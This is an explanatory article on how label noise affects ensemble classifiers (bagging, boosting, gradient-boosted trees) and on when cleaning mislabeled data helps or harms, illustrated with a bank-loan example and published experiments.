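If 25 classifiers each err on 30% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote errs on only 1.7% of cases. For the vote to help, each classifier must also be right more than half the time, because voting amplifies whichever is more common, correct answers or errors. A majority vote of five independent classifiers that each err 60% of the time errs 68% of the time.

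Shared mistakes remove most of this benefit. If all 25 classifiers misclassify the same tenth of cases and their mistakes on the rest are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 10.1% of cases, although each classifier's error rate is still 30%. Majority filters also depend on classifiers making independent mistakes.

When classes overlap, an ensemble's members share mistakes because they all use the same uninformative features, so voting cannot reduce error below the Bayes error. Wrong labels that follow a pattern have a similar effect. If 40% of positives are labeled negative, every member's boundary shifts in the same direction, and so does the boundary of the combined vote.

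### Bagging and random forests

Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in the 1990s, trains each member of the ensemble on its own random sample of the training set. It draws m times from the m training examples, putting each one back, so some appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a sample omits a particular example is (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 36.8% for a large training set. On average, more than a third of the members are therefore trained without a particular mislabeled example.

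Bootstrap sampling does not protect every kind of classifier from label noise. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, which is present in 63.2% of the samples. If that label is wrong, most members still copy it, and the majority vote is wrong too. If each member instead received a random 30% of the examples, only 30% of members would copy the wrong label. The rest would use the next closest example in their samples.

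Decision trees benefit more because a small change in the training set can alter many of their splits. The small leaf that a fully grown tree builds around a mislabelled example covers a slightly different area in each tree, and trees trained without the example have no such leaf. So the majority vote is likely to be wrong only for new cases very close to the example. A random forest makes its trees differ further by considering only a random selection of features at each split.

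### How AdaBoost concentrates on wrong labels

AdaBoost, developed by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, gives every training example a weight, which is equal at first. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the weighted examples, and find its weighted error ε, the share of the total weight that lies on examples it misclassifies.
2. Give this classifier a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) in the final ensemble.
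3. Multiply the weights of the misclassified examples by (1 − ε)/ε, then rescale all weights to add up to 1.

If ε is 30%, a round multiplies the weight of a misclassified example by 7/3 relative to that of a correctly classified one. After five such rounds, an example that every classifier got wrong has about 69 times, or (7/3)⁵ times, the weight of one that every classifier got right.

Reweighting always gives the examples just misclassified half of the total weight, so the next classifier cannot succeed by repeating the same mistakes. This helps with examples that are hard to classify but correctly labeled, but mislabeled examples and those in the region where classes overlap gain weight in the same way. In the running example with clean labels, the best boundary misclassifies 15.9% of examples, and AdaBoost multiplies their weights by 5.3 even though their labels are correct.

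Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured this effect on thyroid records after changing 20% of the labels. The 560 mislabelled training examples soon held half of the total weight, so on average each had four times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

### Bagging and boosting compared

Dietterich compared AdaBoost with bagging and with randomisation, which trains every tree on all the data but picks each split at random from the 20 best. AdaBoost was the most accurate method when he added no noise. In recognising printed letters, for example, the error rate was 12.3% for a single tree, 5.5% for bagging, 2.9% for randomisation and 2.7% for AdaBoost. AdaBoost was significantly better than a single tree on 17 of the 33 datasets and significantly worse on none.

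He then added symmetric noise to nine of the datasets. Each cell in the table gives the numbers of datasets on which the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, and not significantly different.

| Noise rate | Boosting against a single tree | Bagging against a single tree | Bagging against boosting | Bagging against randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
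| 5% | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 0, 3 | 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 |
| 10% | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 0, 4 | 6, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 2 |
| 20% | 3, 6, 0 | 7, 0, 2 | 6, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 7 |

Label noise of 5% was enough to put bagging ahead of boosting. At 20%, boosting was worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets.

The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. Dietterich warns that his significance test finds differences too often, and he chose datasets on which the ensemble methods had already differed. The test labels also contained the added noise, but because that noise was random, it should blur the differences between methods rather than reverse them. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) also found bagging more resilient to noise than boosting.

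Label noise made the bagged trees differ more from one another, which may explain why bagging improved relative to single trees. Dietterich suggests that the trees change substantially because each one's training sample leaves out different mislabelled examples. Randomised trees are all trained on every example, and noise hardly changed how much they varied. Dietterich did not test this explanation directly.

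### A limit on convex boosters

AdaBoost in effect minimises the sum of exp(−m) over the training examples, where m is an example's margin, the total voting weight for its observed label minus the total against it. The penalty grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative, which seemed to explain AdaBoost's trouble with noise. Other boosting algorithms use gentler penalties, such as LogitBoost's ln(1 + exp(−m)), which grows only about linearly.

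Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a gentler penalty does not solve the problem if it is still a convex potential. A convex potential is a smooth, convex penalty that never rises as the margin increases, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins. Because it is convex, it cannot level off for badly misclassified examples.

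Their theorem covers every convex potential and every symmetric noise rate above zero and below one half. In each case, there is a dataset that a weighted vote can classify perfectly, but the booster gets half of its examples wrong after training on labels with that much noise.

The dataset has four examples, all truly positive, and two features, x₁ and x₂. The booster fits weights α₁ and α₂ and predicts "positive" if the score α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ is above zero. Since x₁ is positive for every example, a rule that uses x₁ alone makes no mistakes. The table gives a version for LogitBoost's penalty with 10% noise. The last column shows the scores for α₁ = 2.45 and α₂ = 9.27, the weights that minimise the average penalty.

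| Example | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Puller | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Both penalizers have negative scores, so the booster misclassifies half of the examples. A larger α₁ would correct them, but it would also increase the penalty for flipped labels. With α₁ = 100 and α₂ = 0, the puller and penalizers would have scores of 2, but the large-margin example would have a score of 100 and a penalty of about 100 whenever its label was flipped. Raising α₂ instead keeps the average penalty lower, because it raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's. The resulting average penalty is 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the best rule that uses only x₁.

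Stopping the booster early or putting a fixed limit on the total size of the voting weights does not avoid the failure, though Long and Servedio built a different dataset for the fixed limit. The theorem describes a worst case, in which the dataset depends on the noise rate and the penalty, so it does not show that a little noise ruins boosting on ordinary data.

Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with 4,000 examples and 21 two-valued features, in which an equal vote of all the features would classify every example correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, another booster with a gentler penalty. The equal vote would disagree only with the flipped labels, about 10% of the total.

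The theorem is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' condition for robust losses, which is that a loss's values under all possible labels add up to a constant. With two classes, a convex penalty can meet that condition only if it is a straight line. A sloping straight line is not a convex potential because it does not level off at zero.

### Why the choice of model matters

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, blame the linear model for the failure in Long and Servedio's theorem. They show that a convex booster fails on Long and Servedio's data when it builds a linear rule, but makes the best possible predictions when it builds a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. Many papers published after the theorem shortened it to "noise defeats convex boosters". *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had already pointed out that it was unclear whether the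 loss, the algorithm or the combination was at fault.

The four examples show why. With 10% noise, the ideal score for every example is ln 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability of a positive label. A linear rule with two weights can't give this score to three points with such different features. A decision tree can, because it sets the score of each leaf separately. Even a tree with a single leaf gives every example this score.

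Adding a constant to the linear rule would also be enough for these four examples. It would not help in the experiment with 21 features, where the two classes are equally common and mirror each other.

Long and Servedio had noted that their theorem does not contradict proofs that boosting works with richer models. But richer models can also memorise wrong labels. Mansour and colleagues assume that the booster trains on every possible case, so they do not study how well it predicts new ones. Dietterich's boosted trees were not linear in the features, and they still did badly with 20% noise, so the theorem does not fully explain his results. They probably resulted more from the weight that AdaBoost put on individual wrong labels.

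### Boosters designed for noise

The theorem doesn't apply to boosters with a non-convex penalty, such as BrownBoost. BrownBoost's penalty can level off, so it eventually stops putting more effort into an example it keeps getting wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost's robustness and gives a rule of thumb for choosing its settings. However, such boosters may also give up on rare examples with correct labels.

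Other boosters build a branching program, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. Long and Servedio explain that such boosters provably tolerate symmetric noise at any rate below one half, and classify the four examples perfectly if the rate is below one quarter. These boosters divide the data into separate groups during training, so they probably need a lot of it. "Smooth" boosters limit how much weight any example can receive. They can even tolerate some malicious label changes, but how many depends on how well the simple rules separate the classes.

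### Votes of different algorithms

An ensemble can also combine different learning algorithms. Smith and Martinez (2014), in *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity*, grouped 20 algorithms by how often their predictions differed and took one from each of the nine groups. They compared a vote of these nine with a vote of three of them: a neural network, a random forest and a 5-nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives average accuracy on 54 datasets with symmetric noise in the training labels only. In the last row, each of the nine algorithms first removed the training examples it misclassified.

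| Ensemble | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms | 82.6% | 80.8% | 77.1% | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Nine algorithms | 83.4% | 82.1% | 79.9% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| Nine algorithms, each with a filter | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 73.3% |

The vote of nine lost 11 points between 0% and 40% noise, while the vote of three lost 18. At 20% noise, the vote of nine without filtering also scored higher than a random forest trained on data that the nine had jointly filtered, which reached 78.2%. Filtering improved the vote only at high noise rates, much as Brodley and Friedl found when comparing voting with filtering on land-cover data.

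The experiment does not prove that diversity caused the difference, because the larger ensemble had three times as many members and the three algorithms in the smaller one also came from different groups. Two of those three, the neural network and the random forest, were unusually sensitive to noise. On their own, their accuracy fell from about 81% to 72% at 20% noise, while that of a single decision tree, the 5-nearest-neighbour classifier and a rule learner fell only from about 79% to 74%. The larger ensemble may have done better partly because it included more algorithms that tolerate noise.

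The random forest's result seems to conflict with Dietterich's finding that bagged trees withstand noise better than a single tree. The settings may explain the difference. Dietterich used 200 trees and used the test data to help decide whether to prune them for each dataset, whereas Smith and Martinez used default settings. Averaging reduces the damage from trees that memorise wrong labels, but a bank that expects noisy labels should still compare forests of smaller trees, with more examples in each leaf.

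### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting is now among the most accurate methods for tabular data. It adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the loss left by the earlier trees. With logistic loss, an example affects the next tree in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the example's recorded label. If a clerk recorded a repaid loan as "defaulted" and the model gives it a 95% probability of repayment, 1 − p is 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a similar loan with the correct label.

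This pull never exceeds 1, so 19 such loans with correct labels balance one mislabeled loan in the same leaf. Later trees can still isolate the mislabeled loan. A safe-looking loan that really defaulted has the same pull as one wrongly labeled as a default.

Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues tracked this process in XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024). At first, the model mostly predicted the true labels of mislabelled training examples, but it gradually learned the wrong ones, as neural networks do. With 10% pairflip noise, its predictions for these examples matched the wrong labels as often as the true ones after about 60 rounds. With symmetric noise, this took about 95 rounds. Accuracy on clean test data fell as training continued, and fell faster with pairflip noise.

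Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that gradient-boosted trees resist noise fairly well, especially symmetric noise, and that early stopping helps. *ITBoost* (2026) is less favourable, reporting that an ordinary gradient booster's decision boundary breaks into fragments as noise rises from 10% to 30%. Both findings can hold because the outcome depends on how long training continues. *ITBoost* proposes scoring how far to trust each example's pull on the model, since an example with a large pull may not matter to the true boundary. It reports that this method outperforms leading boosters and neural networks for tabular data when the data are noisy.

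Eisenbürger and colleagues also adapted detectors such as the area under the margin to boosted trees. They report that these detectors judged over 99% of labels correctly at every noise level on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. This is hard to believe at high noise rates. With two classes, knowing whether a label is wrong means knowing the true label, and good classifiers get roughly one Adult case in eight wrong. When 40% of labels are flipped at random, the observed label adds too little information to reduce that error rate to under 1%.

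### Learned combinations of detectors

An ensemble can weight some detectors more heavily than others. Ali and colleagues trained a network to weight eight detectors, using datasets with artificial label noise at six rates. For each dataset, they recorded how well every detector ranked the changed labels above the unchanged ones, and taught the network to give better detectors larger weights.

The best detector depended on the data. Confident learning and logistic regression did relatively well on tables with many zeros or nearly constant features. Nearest neighbours did relatively well when one class was much more common than the others. Label propagation, which spreads labels between similar examples, did much worse when the features had very skewed distributions.

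On average, using these differences was not clearly better than confident learning alone, although the combination's F1 was more than 0.05 higher on one set of genetic variants at noise rates of 40% and 50%. One likely reason is that the detectors share mistakes. Four of the eight rely on held-out probabilities from ordinary classifiers, and two of those four use logistic regression. The method also gives every detector a positive weight, so even poor detectors have some influence, and it uses the same weights for every example in a dataset. Ali and colleagues suggest running only the detector that the network ranks highest. That would save computation and exclude weak detectors, but it would lose any benefit from combining detectors that make different mistakes.

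## When does cleaning the data make a classifier worse?

Cleaning makes a classifier worse when it removes or changes correct labels that the classifier needs. This happens mainly where classes overlap, in rare classes and groups, and where wrong labels are so common that the filter learns them. Overall accuracy may not show the damage, because it can stay the same while the predicted probabilities or the results for a small group get worse.

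### Filtering a region with a 70/30 mix

Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same recorded income, debts and savings. Seventy repaid, 30 defaulted, and every label is correct. A held-out filter predicts "repaid" for all of them, so it removes the 30 defaults as mislabeled. A classifier trained on the remaining 70 loans learns that such applicants never default.

The most likely class is still "repaid", so filtering does not hurt a bank that counts all mistakes equally. But suppose a missed default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer. The bank should then reject anyone whose probability of default is above 20%. If it uses the true probability of 30%, it rejects the whole group and loses 70 good customers, at a cost of 70 units. If it uses the filtered estimate of zero, it lends to everyone, and the 30 defaults cost 120 units. For this group, filtering leads to the wrong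 decision whenever a missed default costs more than 2.3 times as much as a lost customer.

A milder filter can cause the same mistake. Removing half of the defaults leaves 15 defaults among 85 loans, or 17.6%, which is still below the cut-off. If the bank also filters its test set, the measured accuracy for this group can rise from 70% to 100% even though the classifier is no more accurate for new applicants.

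### Why heavy overlap can favour filtering

In one large experiment, however, filters helped most when classes overlapped heavily. In *Predicting noise filtering efficacy with data complexity measures for nearest neighbor classification*, Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2013) made 200 two-class datasets from 34 existing ones and added errors to 0%, 5%, 10% or 15% of the values of each feature. They recorded whether each of eight filters significantly improved a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, then trained a decision tree to predict whether it would from 11 measures of the data.

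The most useful measure, F2, multiplies together the shares of each feature's range in which both classes occur. Filtering generally helped when F2 was above about 0.44. Below that level, filtering was usually unnecessary, and it could do harm if a class consisted of scattered clusters that the filter might delete. On 300 new datasets, filtering only where the rules recommended it (56% of cases) gave significantly better results than filtering every time.

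The choice of classifier explains much of this result. Removing points with untypical labels helps a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier even when those labels are correct. In the running example with clean labels, nearest-neighbour editing lowers the classifier's error rate from 22.5% to 17.3%, close to the Bayes error of 15.9%. The experiment did not test whether filtering worsens predicted probabilities. It also left out datasets with one class more than 2.25 times as large as the other, partly because a filter might delete the smaller class entirely. The added errors were in the features, not the labels.

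F2 is also a crude measure of overlap. For Denil and Trappenberg's four alternating bands, it is 0.5 even when a classifier can separate the classes perfectly.

### Rare examples that networks memorise

A rare training example can be valuable even if no other example supports its label. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this for individual images. Their memorisation score is the difference in how often networks predict an image's label with and without that image in their training data. If 95% of networks trained on a photograph of a rare dog label it correctly, but only 15% of networks trained without it do, its score is 0.80. The photograph's influence on a test image is the difference in how often networks classify the test image correctly with and without the photograph in their training data.

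Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. For any one image, about 2,800 networks had trained on it and 1,200 had not, so they could use the same networks to estimate the effect of removing each image.

They found 18,099 training images, or 36%, with a score above 0.25. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of these, since Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of CIFAR-100's test labels were wrong. A score close to 1 means that networks almost never predict the image's given label unless they have trained on that image. A held-out filter also flags labels that networks fail to predict without training on the image.

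The researchers then looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

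On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with a memorisation score of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or ambiguous.

A real filter might do less harm than the CIFAR-100 result suggests, because Feldman and Zhang chose the images by their effect on the same test set. Most of the strongest influences also came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, although more than 80% of all the influences were weaker than these.

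Loss correction, an alternative to deleting examples, is also less reliable for rare cases. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, proves that it probably does better than memorising the noisy labels when an example has many near-copies, but has a substantial chance of doing worse when the example has few. Suppose two of three near-identical loans have wrong labels. A model that memorises the labels gives the wrong class a probability of 67%, and correcting for 20% symmetric noise raises that to 78%. At that noise rate, exactly two of three labels are wrong 9.6% of the time, whereas most of 25 labels are wrong only 0.04% of the time.

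### Rare classes and groups

A filter can delete most of a rare class, as happened to the fires in Brodley and Friedl's fire-severity data. *Probabilistic Diagnostic Tests for Degradation Problems in Supervised Learning* (Valencia-Zapata, Gonzalez-Canas and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of damage among the side effects of nearest-neighbour editing. Editing reduces overlap and label noise, but it can make classes more unequal in size and leave gaps in the data. SMOTE, which fills such gaps with artificial examples of the rare class, can increase overlap and label noise.

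Cleaning can harm groups of people in the same way. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) describes a disadvantaged group in which most wrong labels were positives recorded as negatives. Ordinary confident learning removed many of the group's correct positive labels, which would deepen the bias. It did worse for this group than removing labels at random. A version that handles each group separately was much better at finding the main errors in both groups.

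Wrong labels left in the data can also harm small groups more than large ones. In tests with artificial label errors, *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that the relative change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times as large for the minority group as for the majority.

### When the filter learns the errors

A filter trained on systematic errors can remove correct labels and keep wrong ones. Suppose that half of 100 similar loans default, but clerks record 40% of the defaults as "repaid". The data contain 30 "defaulted" labels, all correct, and 70 "repaid" labels, of which 20 are wrong. The filter predicts "repaid" for every loan and removes all 30 "defaulted" labels, which raises the noise rate from 20% to 29%. On validation data with the same errors, a classifier that always predicts "repaid" appears 70% accurate, although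 it is right only half the time.

Automatic relabelling does more damage here because it changes the 30 correct labels to "repaid", which leaves 50 of the 100 labels wrong. The predictions of a model trained on the relabelled data match every label, so a second round of cleaning flags none of the errors.

*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) shows how easily accuracy can hide systematic errors. The researchers added errors to 15 tabular datasets, mostly in one direction and concentrated in one group. On unemployment data with 30% of this noise, one neural network's performance looked stable, but the gap in its precision between groups became eight times as large. With 7% of this noise, another network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell by 4.4% on average.

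Checking labels against outside evidence can expose such errors, but a small checked sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate for a rare class. If 10% of loans default, a random sample of 100 will include about ten that actually defaulted. If three of those ten are mislabeled, the true error rate for defaults could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Estimating error rates for each class or group therefore requires a larger checked sample.

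With many classes, automatic relabelling can also replace one wrong label with another. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights a trained network would change to fit each label. The method flags an example if relabelling it as the most similar other class makes the pattern of changes fit its class better. The proposed class was correct for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network, with a median of 73%.

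Relabelling can still raise accuracy. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, used confident learning to flag labels in five datasets about people, then flipped every flagged label, which usually improved accuracy. The flips tended to make recall more equal between groups but precision less equal, so whether the classifier became fairer depended on the measure. The datasets have no verified labels, so the gains in accuracy do not prove that the new labels were right.

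### The Google Play study

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) tested data cleaning on a dataset of 870,514 phone apps. Each app's label records whether it had disappeared from the store by a second observation. The researchers wanted to predict enforcement of the store's rules, but the label is an imperfect measure of this because developers also withdraw apps voluntarily, and some apps that break the rules have not yet been caught.

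They used three detectors. One looked for apps that were unusual among those with the same label, another compared each app with its five nearest neighbours, and the third used held-out predictions from logistic regression. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, under 1% of the data, while 45% were flagged by at least one. The table shows the effect of removing flagged apps from the training data while leaving the test data unchanged.

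| Flagged apps removed | Number removed from training | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.790 |
| Unusual apps | 30,430 | 0.788 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.785 |
| Held-out prediction disagrees | 185,451 | 0.768 |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | 0.769 |

None of the removals helped. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the larger losses, since a similar model trained on only 100,000 apps reached an AUC of 0.794. Flipping the labels that all three detectors flagged lowered the AUC by only 0.0006. With stricter detector settings, flipping changed it by between −0.0055 and +0.0001.

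The researchers then compared the flags with results from VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, and Quark Engine, which rates the risk that an Android app is malicious. Among removed apps that both tools classified as malicious, apps flagged by all three detectors appeared at 0.81 times the expected rate under the loosest criterion and 0.43 times under the strictest. This suggests that some flagged apps were removed for reasons other than malware. It doesn't prove that their labels were wrong, because Google also removes apps for spam and other violations that these tools may not detect. For apps still in the store, the tools provided no useful evidence once the researchers adjusted for the apps' age.

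Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained a model only on apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its AUC was 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they call this the strongest evidence of systematic label inconsistency. But class overlap can also produce an AUC below 0.5, even when every label is correct. In the running example, the best classifier misclassifies 15.9% of examples, all correctly labelled. A linear model trained only on those examples would learn to predict "negative" for high values of x, and its AUC on new data would be about 0.08.

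The test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a better model could still score worse. The researchers acknowledge this may explain their negative result and suggest checking a sample of test labels by hand.

Cleaning worked much better in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Removing flagged images raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. When the labels were clean, the method removed at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points. These photographs probably have much less class overlap than the app data, and in most settings many errors were added. But the method was weaker where classes are similar. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the wrong labels that named a class from a different broad group than the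 correct class, but only 28% of those from the same group.

### Deleting, down-weighting, relabelling or leaving data alone

The best treatment depends on whether the flagged labels are wrong. The table uses the same 100 loan applicants, 30 of them labelled "defaulted", and assumes these 30 labels are either all correct or all wrong. A missed default costs 4 units and a lost good customer costs 1, so the bank rejects the group if the estimated default rate is above 20%.

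| Treatment of the 30 labels | Estimated default rate | Cost if the labels are correct | Cost if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0% | 120 | 0 |
| Count at half weight | 17.6% | 120 | 0 |
| Relabel automatically | 0% | 120 | 0 |
| Leave alone | 30% | 70 | 100 |
| Recheck against account statements | 30% or 0% | 70 | 0 |

If the bank can't recheck the labels, deleting the examples has a lower expected cost than leaving the labels alone when the labels have more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Down-weighting the examples keeps some of the information, but the result depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.7, for example, the estimated default rate would be 23%, and the bank would reject the group.

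When there are many classes, deleting flagged examples can be safer than relabelling them automatically. Suppose 94% of 1,000 flagged labels are wrong and the proposed replacements are right for 73% of those. Relabelling would leave 254 labels still wrong and make 60 correct ones wrong. Deleting the examples would remove all 940 wrong labels, but also the 60 correct ones. Relabelling is more attractive when examples are scarce and someone can check the new labels.

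People also make mistakes, especially on borderline cases. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) studied this in uncertainty sampling, where people label the examples closest to a model's current boundary. Uy tested separately whether this method collects more wrong labels than random sampling and whether errors near the boundary do more harm than the same number elsewhere.

The experiment used records of breast tumours, banknotes and telescope events. A logistic regression model started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more in batches of five. Uy added label errors at average rates of up to 30%, either at random or more often near a boundary estimated by a separate model, and repeated each test 100 times. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two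 classes).

On the tumour data, errors near the boundary reduced this advantage significantly more than random errors did at six of the eight noise rates. There was no such effect on the other two datasets. Uy then raised the random error rate until uncertainty sampling collected about as many wrong labels, on average, as it had with errors near the boundary. After this, errors near the boundary did not do significantly more harm than random errors on any dataset, and on the telescope data they did less harm at two noise rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.

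However, three small experiments with artificial errors cannot rule out an effect of location. Uncertainty sampling still had an advantage on average at 30% noise. Uy recommends measuring the error rate among the labels collected, and using repeated labelling or experts when the labels for uncertain cases may be unreliable.

### Choosing with a checked validation set

To help decide between these treatments, the bank should first check perhaps 50 flagged loans from each class against account statements. If 45 of the 50 flagged defaults have wrong labels, deleting or correcting the rest of the flagged defaults is reasonable. If only ten do, most of the flags are probably due to overlap or rarity, and deleting them would remove mainly real defaults.

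The bank can then train one classifier on each version of the data and compare them on a separate, unfiltered random sample with checked labels. This sample may contain few defaults, so the bank can also check extra loans labelled "defaulted", provided it weights the results back to the original proportions.

A few hundred checked loans can be enough to reveal a large difference in accuracy. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 40 of 400 loans, and the one trained on uncleaned data is right on 28 of these. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of loans and their accuracies differ by one percentage point, the bank needs around 4,000 checked loans for a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

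The bank should compare versions by the costs that matter to it, since accuracy can favour the wrong one. In Uy's telescope data with clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when at most 1% of background events could pass as gamma rays, the share of real gamma rays detected fell by 3.2 points. The bank should compare total losses, the share of defaults caught and the results for each group. It should also set aside some checked loans for a final test, because the best score among many versions may be partly due to chance.
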